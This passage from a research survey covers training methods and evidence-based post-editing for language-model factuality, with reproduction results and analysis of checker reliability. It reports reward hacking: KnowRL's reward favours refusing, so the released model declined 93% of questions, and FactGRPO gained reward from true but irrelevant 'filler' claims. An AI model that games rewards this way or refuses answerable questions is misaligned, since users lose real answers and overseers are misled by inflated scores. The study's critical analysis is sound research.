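| FactAlign, retrained without general data | Change in F1@100 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
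| FactGRPO, a tenth of the training | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, reinforcement learning stage only | Change in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's developers hadn't released its code or reward models, so the researchers rebuilt the training data and had a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B judge how well its own answers followed instructions. FLAME still scored higher than standard training on the factuality of biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of the 5.6 in the original paper. All four versions of the model scored higher than they had in that paper. Ordinary fine-tuning alone scored 53.9, almost as high as FLAME's 54.2. Standard preference training then lowered the score to 51.6, so most of FLAME's lead came from avoiding that loss.

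The reproduction did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. A GPT-4 model rated FLAME's answers better than those from standard training only 37.7% of the time. The substitute reward models may partly explain this result, and the reproduction also used a different judge because the original was no longer available.

FactAlign, Huang and Chen's method, labels an answer good if its F1@100 exceeds a threshold, and a sentence good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. It then uses KTO to train the model on both kinds of label and on general preference data over three rounds, with the model writing new answers for each round. Huang and Chen reported that F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5 on the small model Gemma 2B. Most of this gain came from longer answers, as the number of claims doubled from 67 to 135 while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

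When Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma 2B without the general preference data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. Huang and Chen had also found no gain without those data, so this result doesn't show that the full method fails, but it does suggest that the factuality labels alone can't produce the improvement. The released FactAlign model, which is based on Llama 3 8B, showed the clearest improvement in the reproduction. It made about as many claims as its starting model, but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

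### KnowRL and the reward for refusing

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to answer short factual questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. The model also earns up to a point for the share of facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and gains or loses a point for its format.

Ignoring the last two terms, answering gives an average reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, where p is the probability that the model's answer is right. Refusing gives 1, which is higher whenever p is below two-thirds. The 7-billion-parameter models in these experiments were right on only about 2% of SimpleQA questions, so refusing nearly always gave the higher expected reward.

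Ren and colleagues report that KnowRL cut wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. These percentages correspond to 234 wrong answers, 61 refusals and 5 right answers before training, and 173 wrong answers, 122 refusals and 5 right answers afterwards, so the whole reduction came from refusals. When the researchers penalized refusals instead of rewarding them, 78.7% of answers were wrong, about the same as before training.

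Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions and confirmed the published rise in accuracy on attempted questions. But the model refused 93% of the 500 questions, while its starting model refused 10%. KnowRL got two of its 35 attempts right and the starting model got nine of 449, so accuracy rose only because KnowRL attempted far fewer questions.

Training was also unstable. The released code used a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. Four runs that used this rate or skipped the initial supervised stage refused at least 97% of questions. A run with the supervised stage and the paper's rate refused about 0.2%.

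### FactGRPO and FAITH

For FactGRPO, the researchers could run only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. Precision on biographies rose by one point, compared with 21 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. The reward barely changed during training, so this run shows little about what full training would do. Both groups started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured biographies with VeriScore, but before training one found a precision of 25.9% and the other 35.8%.

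*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell a model how much it knows about each question. The model answers each training question six times. If at least one answer is right, the question counts as known. If all six answers mean the same thing, the model counts as "honest", although this measures consistency. The two tests give four possible states, and the system describes the question's state in words in the prompt. A second model learns to predict the state so that the system doesn't have to sample six answers when in use.

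During FAITH's reinforcement learning, an answer earns a point if it matches the reference answer, plus a bonus between −2 and +2 that depends on the state. The printed formula assigns the state to the question, so every answer to that question gets the same bonus, and the bonus can't teach the model to prefer a refusal to a guess. A refusal also never earns the point, because it never matches the reference answer. In the reproduction, FAITH almost never refused, even though the predictor marked 17% to 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown.

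The full system ends with a model that corrects answers using Wikipedia passages. Amatya and colleagues left this model out because its training data weren't available in time. They had written to the developers of all five methods about gaps between the papers and the released code. By publication, only FAITH's developers had replied, supplying the missing data and confirming they had lost the settings for Llama 3. Without the correction step, reinforcement learning improved precision on two of the four datasets, and the average improvement was much smaller than in the original paper.

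### One model and one test

For the common test, the researchers used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept its original weights fixed and trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. VeriScore checked the long answers, and a language model judged which supported claims were relevant to the prompt. The last two columns below count only claims that are both supported and relevant.

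| Biographies (490) | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

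FAITH had the highest precision because it produced very little text. Its supervised stage trains on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so a biography test is arguably unfair, although they present FAITH as a general method for improving factuality.

FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column was statistically significant, but it disappeared when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23. KnowRL was significantly less precise than the untrained model. On 248 factual instructions of other kinds, no method significantly raised precision or F1@K.

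The short questions brought out larger differences.

| Model | SimpleQA: right / declined / wrong (of 1,000) | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34 / 812 / 154 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 32 / 851 / 117 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 / 813 / 155 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 / 822 / 146 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 52 / 414 / 534 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 / 0 / 951 | 17.0% |

On SimpleQA, FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers than the untrained model but also 380 more wrong ones. Most of the damage came before reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage alone, FactGRPO had already fallen to 23.6% on TruthfulQA and FAITH to 16.5%. Across all the methods tested both before and after the later stage, that stage changed accuracy on short questions by less than one percentage point. The researchers think the supervised stage sets the length and format of answers, leaving later training little to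 change.

The researchers also scored every method's answers with every other method's reward, leaving out FAITH's one-word answers. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. The rewards disagreed with each other and with the common test, so a higher score on one is weak evidence of greater factuality.

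### True claims that don't answer the question

An early FactGRPO run trained the model without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider climate and soil. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model gave facts about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. Restoring the relevance term would have made little difference, since it adds at most 0.1.

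Amatya and colleagues call a supported but irrelevant claim a filler claim. For every method except FAITH, 36% to 46% of the method's 490 biographies (178 to 223) contained at least one. FAITH produced only one filler claim. Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other factual instructions.

They describe FactGRPO's filler as reward hacking, and its reward does rise with the number of filler claims. But 36% of its biographies contained filler, which is at the bottom of the range. Filtering also lowered precision on biographies more for the untrained model than for FactGRPO, though the reverse was true on the other instructions. Much of the filler was evidently there before training, and the reward barely rose during the run, so the run can't show that training taught the model to add more. The earlier experiments by Chen,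 Kulikov and colleagues, in which rewarding detail made answers less useful, are better evidence that training can have this effect.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tries to remove trivially true sentences by checking each one against the question alone. This might catch "Garden designers design and plan gardens", but not a specific, sourced fact about the wrong singer. A relevance check could catch both, but it might also discard useful context.

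### How reliable the checker is

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from the common test, using the evidence VeriScore retrieved but without seeing its verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the evidence supported a claim. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

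VeriScore therefore tends to underestimate precision. The untrained model's biographies averaged 12.0 accepted claims and 15.6 rejected ones. If the same rates applied, the evidence would support about 17 of the 27.6 claims instead of 12. This correction is rough because the sample mixed answers from all the models and the rates exclude claims on which the two people disagreed. When the checker supplies the reward, a model that loses points for well-supported claims may learn to leave them out.

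The relevance judge made the same kind of mistake. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but 55% of those it removed, so the measured effect of filtering is an upper limit on the true effect.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a newer checker built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The checker was better at confirming supported claims than at identifying false ones. It rejected too many claims, even though it was told to label a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. The experts who supplied the reference labels had fact-checking experience, but their agreement was only 0.39 (Krippendorff's alpha).

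Human labels are an unreliable standard for judging checkers. *DeepFact* (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking, and concluded that experts were not reliable without assistance. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined cases in fact-checking benchmarks where a model disagreed with the human label, and found that some of the labels were wrong and others were debatable.

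Other choices in the scoring moved the results more than training did:

- **Evidence.** When the researchers replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 0.351 to 0.140. The other models that gave long answers also lost about twenty points. The order changed too, and FactGRPO became significantly better than the untrained model.
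- **Value of K.** The untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29.
- **Empty answers.** FAITH's precision on the other factual instructions was 0.101 when answers without claims scored zero, and 0.781 when the researchers left those answers out.
- **Claim extraction.** Running VeriScore twice on the same answer produced the same list of claims less than half the time.
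- **Judge.** A different language model changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.

The finding that no method gave a substantial gain therefore depends partly on the use of web search as the source of evidence. FactGRPO's advantage with Wikipedia as the source might mean that the model became more accurate about the basic facts that encyclopedia articles cover, or that it mentioned different facts.

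### How much the results rule out

The common test used a single 8-billion-parameter model, small adapters and one training run per method, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs or whether larger models would benefit more. FactGRPO also received only a fraction of the training used in its published version. A gain as large as the published 21 points on biographies would have been easy to detect, so the test does show that such gains are hard to get with a setup this small, but it doesn't rule them out.

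FLAME was also at a disadvantage in the common test. It is meant to train a model on its own answers, but the researchers reused answers written by Llama 2 70B, the kind of outside text that FLAME was designed to avoid. We can learn less about the method from its weak result there than from the rebuild on Llama 2 70B.

Developers sometimes rerun older methods to compare them with their own, which provides some further evidence. Dong and colleagues applied preference training modelled on FLAME's to short questions. Average precision on questions the model was thought to know rose from 61.5% to 64.3% on Llama 3 8B, but fell from 63.7% to 63.2% on Mistral 7B. Ren and colleagues tested FactTune on a reasoning model called Skywork. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 76% to 43%, but right answers also fell, from seven to one out of 300. Both groups had an interest in their own method performing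 better, and both used short questions to test methods designed for long answers.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports a similar check on a different family of methods, which change how a model chooses its words without retraining it. One method appeared to raise the TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with the test. Without the overlap, and on all 817 questions, it scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model. The results also depended on the judge. On the same 100 answers, one judge's scores showed a gain of 1 point and another's showed a loss of 21.

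Sun suggests that these methods helped older models more because those models started from much lower scores, and that standard training now provides most of the same gains. That could also explain some of the weak results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not FactGRPO's, because its developers reported a large gain on the same model. Sun estimates that a study using the full set of TruthfulQA questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 4.8 points but can't reliably detect one of 2 points.

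## Editing a finished answer against retrieved evidence

The training methods described so far require changing a model's weights. Post-editing works on the finished text, so it can correct the output of any model. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) calls it a practical solution for models that users can't retrain. WebGPT and GopherCite found their evidence before they answered, but in post-editing the model answers from memory and a search for evidence follows. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) calls this approach post-generation attribution.

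An editor can make any text agree with its sources by rewriting it completely, so researchers measure both attribution and preservation. Attribution is the degree to which identified sources support the text, and preservation is the degree to which the edited text keeps the original's intent and wording.

### Filling in hidden words

Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, wanted to train a model to rewrite false claims so that Wikipedia would support them. They had no large collection of false claims paired with corrections, so they used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence for or against them. During training, their system, EFEC, hides some of the words in a claim, and the model learns to restore them using the remaining words and the evidence. When the system corrects a claim, a separate component hides the words that are probably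 wrong, and the model fills the gaps. For example, if "1874" is hidden in a claim about when the Ostrey Viaduct opened, and the retrieved page gives 1872, the model should fill the gap with 1872.

The correction only works if the system hides the right words. In a claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, the system hid nearly everything except the wrong year, so the model couldn't correct the year. When the system hid too much, the model changed the subject, turning a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign into one about her date of birth.

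Thorne and Vlachos required a correction to be intelligible, supported by the evidence and aimed at the actual error. In their example, the claim that France is in South America should be corrected to say that France is in Europe. Changing it to "France is a republic" would produce a supported sentence but would not correct the location. Raters checked 200 outputs from each system against these requirements.

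| Training | Evidence | Intelligible | Supported | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a language model guesses the hidden words) | None | 48.0% | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| Restoring hidden words, best version | Retrieved | 89.3% | 57.9% | 40.0% |
| Claims paired with corrections | Retrieved | 97.7% | 64.7% | 48.9% |
| Claims paired with corrections | Chosen by people | 98.9% | 88.9% | 68.9% |

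The paired corrections in the last two rows came from FEVER's original annotators, who had altered true sentences from Wikipedia. Training on these pairs raised the share of corrected errors by about 9 points. Replacing retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by people raised it by 20, so finding the right passage was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Thorne and Vlachos also warn that errors introduced by annotators may not resemble those in real documents.

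*Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) objects that this setup can reward a correction that the system's evidence doesn't contain. The criticism is fair for the automatic scores, which compare the output with a reference sentence, but the raters did check for support. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) still hides words and fills them in from evidence, but now uses a large language model.

### Imitating people who check drafts

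LaMDA, a Google chat model with 137 billion parameters, learned to revise its replies from crowdworkers' revisions. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowdworkers talk to the model or read earlier conversations and decide which statements needed checking. The crowdworkers then searched for evidence and rewrote the statements to match it, adding the addresses of any web pages they used. This produced about 40,000 turns of conversation.

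Fine-tuning on these records taught LaMDA to write a search query based on a conversation and a draft reply, then use the results to write either a revised reply or another query. If the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the revised reply should give 35.

In one conversation, a user asked about Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. LaMDA's draft praised her later work and claimed that she had inspired the artist Miró, although he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. Two searches found nothing to support the claim. The final reply dropped the claim rather than correcting it, left out the remarks about her later work, and added a sourced statement that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture.

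Raters judged LaMDA's replies to 784 turns of conversation. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, sources supported 57.9% before any fine-tuning, 67.9% after fine-tuning for quality and safety, and 73.2% once LaMDA had also learned to search and revise. The published figures imply that this last stage also raised the share of replies making such claims from about 74% to 85%. Replies with supported claims rose from 50.5% to 62.3% of all replies, while those with unsupported claims fell only from about 24% to 23%.

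### How RARR works

EFEC and LaMDA both needed thousands of training examples. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), an editor that needs only a few examples in its instructions. RARR uses PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, for everything except searching and ranking the results.

The main example is a sentence about a British children's sitcom: "Millie Inbetween premiered on 24 February 2014 on CBBC." RARR handles it as follows:

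1. PaLM sees six worked examples and writes questions covering everything in the text that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions. Here they include "When did Millie Inbetween premiere?" and "What channel was Millie Inbetween on?"
2. The system searches Google for each question and takes five web pages. It cuts them into overlapping snippets of up to four sentences, and a smaller model scores each snippet's relevance to the question. The system keeps only the best one. For the first question, this is a passage from a fan site dating the first series to 1 October 2014. For the second, it is a comedy website's description of the show as a CBBC sitcom.
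3. PaLM works out what answer the text gives to the first question and what answer the snippet gives, then decides whether they agree. The dates differ, so the text needs an edit.
4. PaLM identifies the words that are wrong and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. The sentence now gives the date as 1 October 2014.
5. The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. This one takes nine single-character changes in a sentence of 55 characters, so it stands.
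6. The system repeats the test with the next question and the edited text. The text and the second snippet both give CBBC as the channel, so PaLM makes no edit.
7. The system attaches up to five snippets as an attribution report, which here contains the passages about the date and the channel.

PaLM's full answer, simplified here, also listed BBC One as the channel and two people as producers, so a complete check would need at least one more edit and one more search.

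The agreement test is limited to one question because a snippet may differ from the text in ways that don't matter. Gao and colleagues have PaLM write out its reasoning before it gives a result in both the agreement step and the editing step. In the editing step, PaLM first identifies the faulty words, which keeps it from rewriting the rest.

To choose the attribution report, the system considers every set A of at most five snippets and picks the one with the highest value of

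Σᵢ max relevance(qᵢ, e), taking the maximum over snippets e in A,

where the qᵢ are the questions. This favours a set with something relevant to each question over five snippets about the same one. But relevance isn't support, so a snippet in the report may be about a claim without backing it. Gao and colleagues recommend marking the unattributed parts of the text, so that readers don't take the report as evidence for all of it.

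The procedure takes a lot of computation. For a pooled list of eight questions, RARR runs eight searches and calls PaLM 11 times even if it changes nothing, or 19 times if every snippet leads to an edit.

### Measuring both sides of an edit

Raters score each sentence 1 if the attribution report supports everything in it and 0 otherwise, and the text's attribution is the average of these scores. This is stricter than counting claims, because one unsupported detail makes the whole sentence score 0. If attribution is 40%, the share of claims that lack support may therefore be less than 60%. An editor that fixes only one of two errors in a sentence also gets no credit.

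Preservation combines a human judgment with a count of changed characters:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance/original length, 0).

Intent is 1 if a rater decides that the edited text fully preserves the original's intent, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation.

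Without the preservation measure, an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the answer with a retrieved page, since every page supports itself. For example, an answer might say "The viaduct opened in 1874. It carries one track." while the evidence gives 1872 and confirms the single track. The table is based on the assumption that raters consider the intent lost if the editor deletes a sentence or replaces the whole text.

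| Version | Attribution | Preservation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 1874 becomes 1872 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| First sentence deleted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Long passage from the page pasted in | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Neither measure tests whether the text is true. Raters counted a sentence as attributed if any snippet supported it, even if another contradicted it. For intent, they were instructed to ignore factual differences and compare only the type and amount of information. One example in their instructions treats two passages as very similar even though one gives the budget of Britain's health service as £176.5 billion and the other as £118 billion. Without this rule, raters would penalize every correction, but it also means an edit based on a misleading page can score as well as a genuine correction.

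The preservation score can also penalize good edits. If an answer rests on a false premise, correcting it may require rewriting most of it, which lowers the score and may exceed RARR's limit on edit size. In a conversation, where many different replies would be acceptable, developers may reasonably accept lower preservation in exchange for better attribution.

### What raters found

Gao and colleagues edited three kinds of text, with 150 test passages of each. The first was PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, the factual questions also used to test GopherCite. The second was PaLM's step-by-step reasoning about yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, and the third was LaMDA's replies to conversational questions from QReCC. They compared RARR with LaMDA's search-and-revise step and with the version of EFEC trained on paired corrections.

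| Text and editor | Attribution before → after | Intent preserved | Preservation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions: LaMDA | 18.3% → 30.4% | 26.0% | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| Natural Questions: RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| StrategyQA: EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| StrategyQA: LaMDA | 15.8% → 27.0% | 40.0% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
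| StrategyQA: RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| QReCC: EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| QReCC: LaMDA | 16.0% → 27.1% | 21.3% | 12.0% | 16.6% |
| QReCC: RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% | 41.5% |

EFEC and RARR start with the same attribution scores because EFEC used the evidence RARR found. LaMDA ran its own searches, so its starting scores differ.

After RARR's edits, 56.6% of the sentences in the Natural Questions answers were still unattributed, down from 64.6%, a relative reduction of 12%. On StrategyQA, 68.5% of sentences remained unattributed, and on QReCC, 71.7% did. Gao and colleagues write that RARR's largest gain was 13 points, but their results show a gain of 15.1 points on QReCC.

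Many of these unattributed sentences may be true. Some state common knowledge, such as that video games require electricity, and searches for supporting evidence tend to return articles on related topics instead. RARR also tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence for or against it, so invented details can survive too. Deleting every unattributed sentence would raise attribution but remove correct information.

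EFEC improved attribution more than RARR on all three kinds of text, mostly by cutting text. Because it was trained on single sentences, it often summarized a passage in one sentence or dropped the later ones. One passage named the head of an Indian government pay commission, correctly gave 2014 as the year the commission began, and wrongly gave 2016 as the year it reported. EFEC kept only the start date, and raters scored the result 100% for attribution and 0% for preservation. LaMDA wrote about the commission's salary recommendations instead and scored 0% on both. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and scored 100% for attribution.

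The comparison favours RARR, the only one of the three systems built to keep the original text. Gao and colleagues had to give LaMDA an artificial conversation, starting with "Tell me something interesting", so that it could edit passages that weren't dialogue. They present the results as evidence that the earlier systems weren't designed for this task, not as proof that RARR is the best method.

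Comparing RARR with no editing is a more demanding test. Attaching RARR's evidence to the unedited text would give 100% preservation and the attribution scores from before editing, for an F1 of 52.3% on Natural Questions, 39.4% on StrategyQA and 23.3% on QReCC. RARR beats these figures by about 5, 7 and 18 points. EFEC does far worse than no editing on the first two datasets. F1 gives preservation a lot of weight, and a user who cares mainly about errors might give it less.

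### Questions, agreement and model size

Gao and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of RARR and used automatic measures to see how much each part contributed. To score a sentence's attribution, a model estimates the probability that each snippet supports it, and the highest probability becomes the score. These scores correlated well with the raters' judgments (0.74) but were higher, at 54.9% for RARR on Natural Questions where raters gave 43.4%. A single snippet also has to support the whole sentence. Neither snippet quoted for Millie Inbetween gives both the date and the channel, so even the corrected sentence might score poorly. The preservation score in the table counts only changed characters.

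| Version | Attribution, Natural Questions | Preservation, Natural Questions | F1, Natural Questions | F1, StrategyQA | F1, QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 45.6% → 54.9% | 89.6% | 68.1% | 60.0% | 43.1% |
| No agreement test | 45.6% → 50.6% | 82.6% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 41.2% |
| Whole passage as the search query | 45.4% → 47.2% | 98.4% | 63.8% | 46.4% | 34.0% |
| Each sentence as a search query | 49.1% → 52.1% | 97.0% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 32.6% |

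Without the agreement test, the editor revised the text for every snippet, even when nothing conflicted. One passage said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for invasive marine species, but the editor replaced the currents with ballast water. On Natural Questions, removing the test lowered both attribution and preservation. On StrategyQA, attribution rose slightly and preservation fell, leaving F1 unchanged.

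Searching for the whole passage worked badly because the results didn't focus on the doubtful parts. On two of the three datasets, searching for each sentence appears to work as well as asking questions. In the version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues report that F1 on Natural Questions had a standard deviation of 1.0 across three runs of RARR, so the difference between 68.1% and 67.8% means little.

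However, sentence queries tend to find pages that repeat the sentence. For a claim that California grows the most peaches, the sentence query found an article that said the same. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. The question led to an edit, which lowered preservation, so the sentence query got a better F1. Neither score depends on which article was right. Sentence queries also work best when the text resembles a web page. When Gao and colleagues excluded Wikipedia from the search, F1 on Natural Questions fell to 60.3% with sentence queries and 64.3% with questions.

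A smaller, 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM wrote questions nearly as well as the large one. On Natural Questions, attribution after editing was 54.6% when the small model only wrote the questions, but 49.9% when it also edited the answers. GPT-3 did slightly better than the large PaLM, and replacing Google with Bing made almost no difference. The public code for *RARR* uses Bing and OpenAI's models. For quick tests, it can also have a language model write the evidence instead of searching for it, but the instructions say never to do this to improve attribution, because the generated evidence may contain hallucinations.

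### How much room was left

To estimate how well an editor could do, Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the Natural Questions answers by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. Preservation was 88%, which gives an F1 of 93.6%, compared with RARR's 57.0%. The estimate is rough, since it covers few answers and rests on the researchers' own judgment. Still, the hand edits scored only about five points higher than RARR's 83.1% on preservation, but more than twice as high on attribution. Full attribution evidently doesn't require much more rewriting than RARR already did, but it does require finding the right evidence and changing the right words.

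RARR was good at finding evidence about distinct people, films and events, and at correcting names and numbers. It did poorly on text about obscure people, opinions or abstract ideas. For example, if a news summary mentioned a John Doe whose home a storm had destroyed, the search might return a different John Doe. By the automatic measure, RARR's edits lowered attribution for a set of news summaries from 18.3% to 16.9%. On answers to ELI5 questions, many of which gave opinions, RARR changed little, and attribution rose only from 18.5% to 18.9%. EFEC raised attribution on these answers from 18.2% to 41.2%, but its preservation score was only 17.2%, compared with 97.2% for RARR.

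Gao and colleagues also tested whether the edited texts still served their original purpose. For Natural Questions, PaLM extracted a short answer from each passage, and the researchers compared it with the known answer. RARR's edits raised accuracy by roughly 5%, which is the best evidence that they made answers more correct rather than just closer to a web page. For StrategyQA, PaLM used the edited reasoning to answer yes or no, and accuracy fell with all three editors, by up to 2.6%. Gao and colleagues suspect that misleading search results caused the drop. RARR also leaves later steps of an argument unchanged after correcting an earlier one.

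Newer models haven't removed these limits. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, ran RARR with GPT-3.5, Gemini and two Llama models. On Natural Questions, attribution, measured automatically, rose from 44–52% before editing to 54–63% afterwards. They argue that RARR's questions can miss facts or go off topic. For example, an answer about the danger posed by the volcano Mount Rainier led to a question about its height. Gao and colleagues, however, had found that the questions covered everything in more than 80% of the 40 passages they checked.

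Yan and colleagues' alternative, FIDES, splits the answer into facts and searches for each one. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, it reached 66.5% attribution before making any edits, compared with 50.8% for RARR, and editing then added only 1.6 points. Part of the difference may be because FIDES, unlike RARR, combines several snippets to support one sentence. Still, the result fits EFEC's large gain from better evidence. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, likewise found that retrieval mattered most for attribution, whether models cited sources while writing or added them afterwards.

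## Wrong edits, and the designs meant to prevent them

An editor that relies on retrieved evidence can make a correct text worse. Gao and colleagues published several of RARR's mistakes along with its scores, and later editors are designed to avoid one or more of them. Attribution scores often miss these mistakes because they can also rise when an editor deletes a true claim that lacks a source or rewrites a true claim to match an incorrect page. Researchers also need to count the correct claims an editor spoils, but few have done so.

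### Irrelevant and misleading evidence

One of RARR's test passages said that *In the Heat of the Night*, an American police drama, aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. NBC was correct, but the search returned a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that reran it much later, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV. The page was accurate about where to watch the series now but didn't name the original broadcaster.

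Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, trained a small editor partly to ignore such distractions. They started with about 6,000 questions, collected web passages for each, and had GPT-3.5 summarize up to four relevant ones. GPT-3.5 then put errors into the summary. In one example, it changed Dan Campbell from head coach of the Detroit Lions to assistant coach and his 23 years in the National Football League to 19. The editor, a fine-tuned T5-large, learned to restore the original summary from the corrupted one and the passages. When a question had fewer than four relevant passages, the researchers added less relevant ones, which helped the editor learn to ignore irrelevant evidence. The dataset cost about $250.

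PURR edits a text using a set of snippets. It reads all the snippets together, whereas RARR reads them one at a time, so PURR could compare the MeTV page with any snippet that named NBC. On the three kinds of text used to test RARR, PURR raised automatically measured attribution by 10 to 16 points, compared with 7 to 10 for RARR, and changed slightly less of the text.

Better searches also reduce the risk. FIDES, the editor by Yan and colleagues that searches for each claim separately, first replaces pronouns with names, so a search for "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" includes "Mount Rainier". Yan and colleagues found that, with GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, 75% of FIDES's evidence, by length, supported at least one sentence of the edited answer, compared with 51% for RARR.

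*Mask-to-Correct+* combines several search methods, because each can fail on different claims. For the false claim that the song "One Dance" was by a Mexican, a keyword search returned a page about the Mexican Hat Dance, while two other methods found that the song was by the Canadian rapper Drake. The system makes up to ten copies of a claim, each with a different word or phrase hidden. A language model fills each gap using passages from one search method, and a scoring formula picks the best result. The system repeats this with each of four search methods and returns the version with the most votes.

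Voting helped very little. On general claims from FEVER, it raised Qwen2.5's score on SARI, the main measure of edit quality, from 50.4 with the best single search method to 50.7. On scientific claims, it lowered the score from 41.7 to 38.5, probably because weaker searches outvoted the best one. Voting can also discard a correct answer. For a claim that there were 417 Mormons in 2017, one candidate gave the correct figure of 15,882,417, but the winning version gave 64,123.

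### Outdated and conflicting sources

A relevant page can still be wrong. In the earlier peach example, one article named California as the top producer and a newer one named South Carolina, and either could have served as evidence.

RARR keeps only one snippet per question, so it can rarely detect conflicting evidence. If the snippets for two questions conflict, the later one can determine what the final text says, because RARR edits the text to match each snippet in turn.

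Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, built an editor that weighs sources against each other. It takes a question and a long answer and returns a corrected answer:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it can stand alone.
2. A search finds passages for every claim.
3. A model judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and with what probability.
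4. The system combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 0.5, and a passage from a source considered reliable starts at 0.99.
5. A language model rewrites the answer. It corrects claims below 0.5 using the passages linked to them and removes claims at exactly 0.5.
6. The system scores the new version and keeps it only if factual precision has risen. It then repeats the process until precision reaches a target or stops rising.

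A claim stays at 0.5 if no passage bears on it, or if the evidence for and against it is equally strong. Any imbalance makes the system treat the claim as true or false. Several pages that repeat an outdated figure could therefore outweigh one current page, unless the developer gives the current page more weight.

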